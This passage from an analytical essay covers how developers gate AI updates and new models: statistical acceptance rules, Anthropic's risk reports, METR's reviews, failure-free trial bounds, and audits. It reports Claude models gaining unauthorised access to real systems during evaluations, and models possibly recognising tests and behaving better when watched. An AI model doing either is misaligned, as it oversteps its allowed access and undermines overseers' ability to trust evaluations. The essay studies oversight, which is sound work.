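An update can also damage abilities the agent already has. Cai and colleagues analyse this damage in terms of average task reward. A gate that used an average safety score in the same way would have the same limits, although their theory doesn't address safety directly.

Let J be the agent's average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let Z be the share of its outputs that fail. An update changes J by

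L + (1 − Z) × R,

where L is the contribution from tasks the incumbent failed, and R is the average change on tasks it had solved. Suppose the score is pass or fail and Z = 0.1. An update that fixes half of the failures contributes L = 0.05. If it also breaks one in 18 of the tasks that used to work, the loss cancels the gain.

Cai and colleagues' main validation rule sets an allowance, d, for the average size of the change on solved tasks, counting changes in both directions. The gate accepts an update only if the measured change is within d and the measured gain on failed tasks is large enough to pay for the worst case, in which the whole allowance turns out to be a loss. With ε for the total measurement error, the gain must exceed

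(1 − Z) × d + ε.

But L can't be greater than 1 − J, the distance to a perfect score. As long as the measurements stay within their error limits, the gate can therefore accept an update only while J is below

1 − (1 − Z) × d − ε.

With Z = 0.1, d = 0.05 and ε = 0.03, this ceiling is 1 − 0.045 − 0.03 = 0.925. (An agent can have both Z = 0.1 and J = 0.925 only if failed outputs earn partial credit. With a pass-or-fail score, J equals 1 − Z, and the same values of d and ε give a ceiling of about 0.924.)

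Suppose J has reached 0.93 and a candidate has a measured gain of 0.05 on failed tasks and changes nothing else. The gate rejects it because the rule requires a gain of 0.075. Lowering d to 0.01 would raise the ceiling to 0.961, but the gate would then reject useful updates with larger side effects. A very small allowance is also hard to meet because random variation between runs can look like change.

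The alternative is to subtract the losses actually measured for each candidate, in place of the full allowance. The gate then accepts if

L − (1 − Z) × (measured loss) − ε > 0,

provided that the measured loss is also within a set limit. If the total error is still 0.03, the harmless candidate has a margin of 0.05 − 0 − 0.03 = 0.02, and the gate accepts it. The old ceiling came from charging every candidate for losses it might not have caused. Measurement error still limits progress as J approaches 1.

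Both rules limit the average loss, which can stay small even when a few losses are severe. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents five chances to update themselves on simulated trading tasks and retested an early skill after three unrelated tasks. With a method called SkillOpt, the average loss was 0.53 points greater than for an agent that never updated, but the average loss over the worst tenth of cases was 5.2 points greater. A safeguard that matters only in rare situations could likewise disappear without changing the average much.

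### Too few good proposals or too little evidence

When a gate stops accepting updates, the proposer may have stopped producing good ones, or the gate may lack the evidence to identify them. More testing helps only in the second case. Cai and colleagues suggest generating a large sample of proposals from the same starting point and testing all of them, including those the gate rejected, on tasks that neither the proposer nor the gate has used. This gives upper and lower limits for P, the share of proposals that meet the target.

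If even the upper limit is small, good proposals are scarce. If the lower limit is substantial and further tests confirm that the gate rejected good candidates, the gate needs more evidence. If the limits are far apart, the developer can't yet tell which is the case.

The Python experiment had 72 batches of four proposals, and about a third of the proposals seemed good enough. If each proposal really had a one-third chance of being good enough, independently of the others, a batch would contain at least one good proposal with probability 1 − (2/3)⁴, or about 80%. Even if each proposal's chance were only 10%, the probability would be 34%. The gate accepted an update from only 2 of the 72 batches.

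Later runs supported one rejected candidate, putting its contribution on failed tasks at 0.055 or more with 95% confidence, above the required 0.05. With more test data, it could have met the existing standard.

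## A developer assessing its own successive models

The largest update a developer makes is a new model, which can change almost all of a system's behaviour at once. The gate is then usually a group of people at the developer, who weigh many kinds of evidence and record their reasons. Anthropic publishes such an assessment every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers its models as of July 15, 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of it in October and agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but thought the evidence was weak.

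### Anthropic's case

The part that METR reviewed concerns misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend. It deals mainly with Claude Mythos 5 and a more capable unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic argues that these models are unlikely to have strong abilities to cause harm covertly, and that the misalignment it already knows about should do little damage. It also considers it very unlikely that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that nobody has noticed. It gives four lines of evidence for this last claim.

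| Evidence | How likely Anthropic thinks such misalignment is |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with deliberately adversarial training | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training these models received | Somewhat unlikely |
| Tests of the models' alignment | Unlikely |

No single line of evidence is enough to support "very unlikely", so the conclusion depends on how independent the four lines are. Suppose each is three times as probable if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. The combined likelihood ratio would be 81 if the four were independent, but could be little more than 3 if all four would miss the same hidden flaw.

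Anthropic also relies on safeguards, such as monitoring and reviewing code changes. It judges them "likely" to prevent a catastrophe if the misalignment is known or appears only in some contexts, but only "somewhat likely" if it is pervasive and unknown. It acknowledges that a model's covert abilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes and that a model's behaviour could change suddenly with scale. It raised its overall rating from "very low" to "low", but noted that the evidence could still plausibly support the earlier rating.

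### Why METR agreed

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

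The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions after Anthropic commented.

A safety case based on limited capabilities soon goes out of date. The risk is the probability that a model is misaligned, multiplied by the probability that a misaligned model of that ability causes a catastrophe. If these were 5% and 0.1%, the risk would be 0.005%. If the next model were ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe when misaligned, the risk would rise to 0.05%, even if its alignment tests gave the same results. The developer therefore has to show again for every model that its capabilities are limited, and this gets harder as tests stop registering improvement. Anthropic's most concrete task-based tests of research ability have begun to reach that point,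 according to a news item on the trading platform Webull.

METR had once before accepted a conclusion but not the evidence given for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report that covered AI automating research. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of its own tests and because there had been no public reports of the model automating a key field since its release. It criticised Anthropic's staff survey for its small sample and vague questions, and for counting a missing answer as a "no".

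In the August report, Anthropic held, with less confidence than before, that its models hadn't reached the level of research ability that would trigger extra safeguards. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed this early warning threshold.

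Outsiders can't easily judge who is right. METR also published a longer study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him defending the redactions. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but thinks that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster and so increase the risks that worry METR.

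### How much a passed evaluation is worth

METR's doubt about detection comes down to a likelihood ratio. Suppose a safe model passes an evaluation 95% of the time and an unsafe one passes 80% of the time. Before the test, the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is unsafe. After a pass, that chance is

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 8.6%.

A failure would be more informative and would raise the suspicion to 31%. But most unsafe models pass, so the developer will usually learn very little.

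With independent evaluations of this kind, it would take 14 passes in a row to bring the suspicion below 1%, and even a safe model would pass all 14 only 49% of the time.

Correlated evaluations are much less informative. Suppose half of all unsafe models have a flaw that the tests never trigger, so they pass 95% of the time, just as safe models do. The other half pass 65% of the time, which keeps the overall pass rate for unsafe models at 80%. Fourteen passes would now leave the probability that the model is unsafe at about 5.3%, and further passes would hardly change it, because nearly all of that probability comes from flaws the tests can't reveal.

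Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic is concerned models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe. If an unsafe model passed 94% of the time because it behaved better whenever it recognised a test, one pass would lower the estimated probability that the model is unsafe only from 10% to 9.9%.

### Ten thousand trials without a failure

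A developer can also count how often a model fails. If it fails each trial independently with probability f, it will get through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−nf). This equals 5% when nf is ln 20, or about 3. So after n trials with no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that

f < 3/n.

If a model passes n independent trials without a failure, the statistical rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate at about 3/n. With 10,000 failure-free trials, the limit is 0.03%. That would still allow up to 300 failures a day in a model that handles a million requests a day.

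Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, described how little a failure-free record reveals about future failures. If an assessor starts with no reason to favour any failure rate over another and then sees n trials without a failure, the probability that the next n trials will also be failure-free is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half.

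The rule applies to one version of the model, under the conditions of the trials. If users send different requests from the ones in the trials, the failure rate they see could exceed 0.03%. The rule also assumes that someone notices every failure. If reviewers catch only half of them, the limit doubles to 0.06%.

A developer can easily miss failures in its own models. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed some transcripts, and that in August staff found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude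 Opus 4.6. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

METR (2026) reviewed the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 in March, before anyone had noticed the January incident. METR wrote that it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents. The January incident doesn't contradict that record, because it happened in a test without the usual cyber safeguards. But how much a record without known incidents shows depends on how well people have looked for them. The Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the company started checking its own transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI had made a similar failure public. Anthropic's check began eight days after the date to which the August risk report applies, and at least two of the four incidents had happened months earlier.

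### Carrying evidence to a new version

Strictly speaking, the count of failure-free trials returns to zero when a new model replaces the old one, but developers still want to use what they learned from earlier models. Anthropic lists "experience with prior models" as evidence in the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, and again in August. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic's 2025 pilot assessment was also meant to cover future models within a stated scope.

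A developer can treat each of its models as a single trial of its methods, but there have been few models. If ten had all turned out to be free of severe misalignment, the developer could be 95% confident only that its methods produce severe misalignment in fewer than 26% of models (using the exact formula, because the 3/n approximation is too rough for ten trials). Applying this bound to the eleventh model assumes that it comes from the same process as the first ten, and that somebody would have noticed if one of those ten had been misaligned.

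A stronger argument is that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Suppose a developer is 95% confident that the old model's failure rate is below some limit, and 90% confident that the new model is no worse. By the union bound, it can be at least 85% confident that the new model is also below the limit. These doubts add up across replacements, as error rates do. With 99% confidence at each replacement, ten replacements would lower the guaranteed confidence from 95% to 85%. With 95% confidence at each one, it would fall to 45%.

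A developer that is certain its new version is better still can't reuse everything it believed about the old one. Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues (2020) proved this in *On reliability assessment when a software-based system is replaced by a thought-to-be-better one*. An assessor who takes the range of failure rates thought plausible for the old software, applies it to the new software, and then updates it with new tests can end up too optimistic.

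Suppose, for example, that the target is at most one failure in 10,000 trials, and that the old model was equally likely to have a failure rate of one in 10,000 or one in 100. The new model is no worse in either case, and it completes 1,000 trials without a failure. If the assessor assumes the same two possible rates for the new model, the chance that it misses the target is 0.005%, because a model that fails once in 100 trials would almost never get through 1,000 without a failure. But if the update improved the worse rate from one in 100 to one in 1,000, the remaining faults are harder to find. A model with that rate would get through the trials 37% of the time, so the chance that the new model misses the target is 29%.

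Something similar could happen when developers train a new model to avoid the failures they found in the last one. Training removes the frequent failures first, and the same tests are then less informative about the rare ones. So the developer needs more than a higher test score to believe that the improvement extends to failures it hasn't seen. Anthropic wrote, in a post quoted in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, that calling a model safer than its predecessor means that "it scored better on a set of evals someone built".

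A developer that treats good behaviour in one model as evidence about the next has to treat bad behaviour the same way. Anthropic was less concerned about the January incident partly because many of the behaviours had "changed considerably" across model generations, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. That may well be true, but if training changes behaviour that much, good behaviour in an old model is also weaker evidence about a new one.

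### Who proposes and who decides

AI systems now do a good part of the work of producing the next model. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own.

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautioned that some of the rise may reflect which tasks researchers chose to hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

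Researchers working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea came from a person but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

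People also still operate the gate. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Fortune (2026) reports that high-level planning makes up very little of the work they hand to agents.

So the proposer is speeding up faster than the people who judge its output. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI assistance was a large part of the reason. If a developer released models twice as often, each would be in use for half as long. With the same number of users, each model would go through half as many trials, and the limit from the rule of three would double. By the channel argument, a longer sequence of models also needs slightly more evidence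 about each one to stay within the same lifetime budget.

### Annual audits

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra on November 18. If a developer released a model every two months, five of the year's six models would already have a successor by the time of the audit. If an early model had a serious flaw, the developer might have used that model to help build several others before an auditor saw it.

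An audit could still cover every release by examining the developer's procedure for approving models, much as the FDA authorises a change plan for a medical device. The auditor would need to see acceptance criteria fixed before testing, the results for rejected candidates, and how long the developer took to discover past incidents. The auditor could also check some releases in full. If the developer had departed from its procedure for one of six releases, checking one at random would catch the departure with probability 1/6, and checking three would catch it with probability 1/2.

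The time since the last review is a poor guide to when a new one is due. Jurkovic and colleagues accepted Anthropic's verdict mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and a single release can change that. A developer could agree in advance to an outside review whenever a model exceeds a set level of capability, and use the annual audit to check that it had followed this rule.
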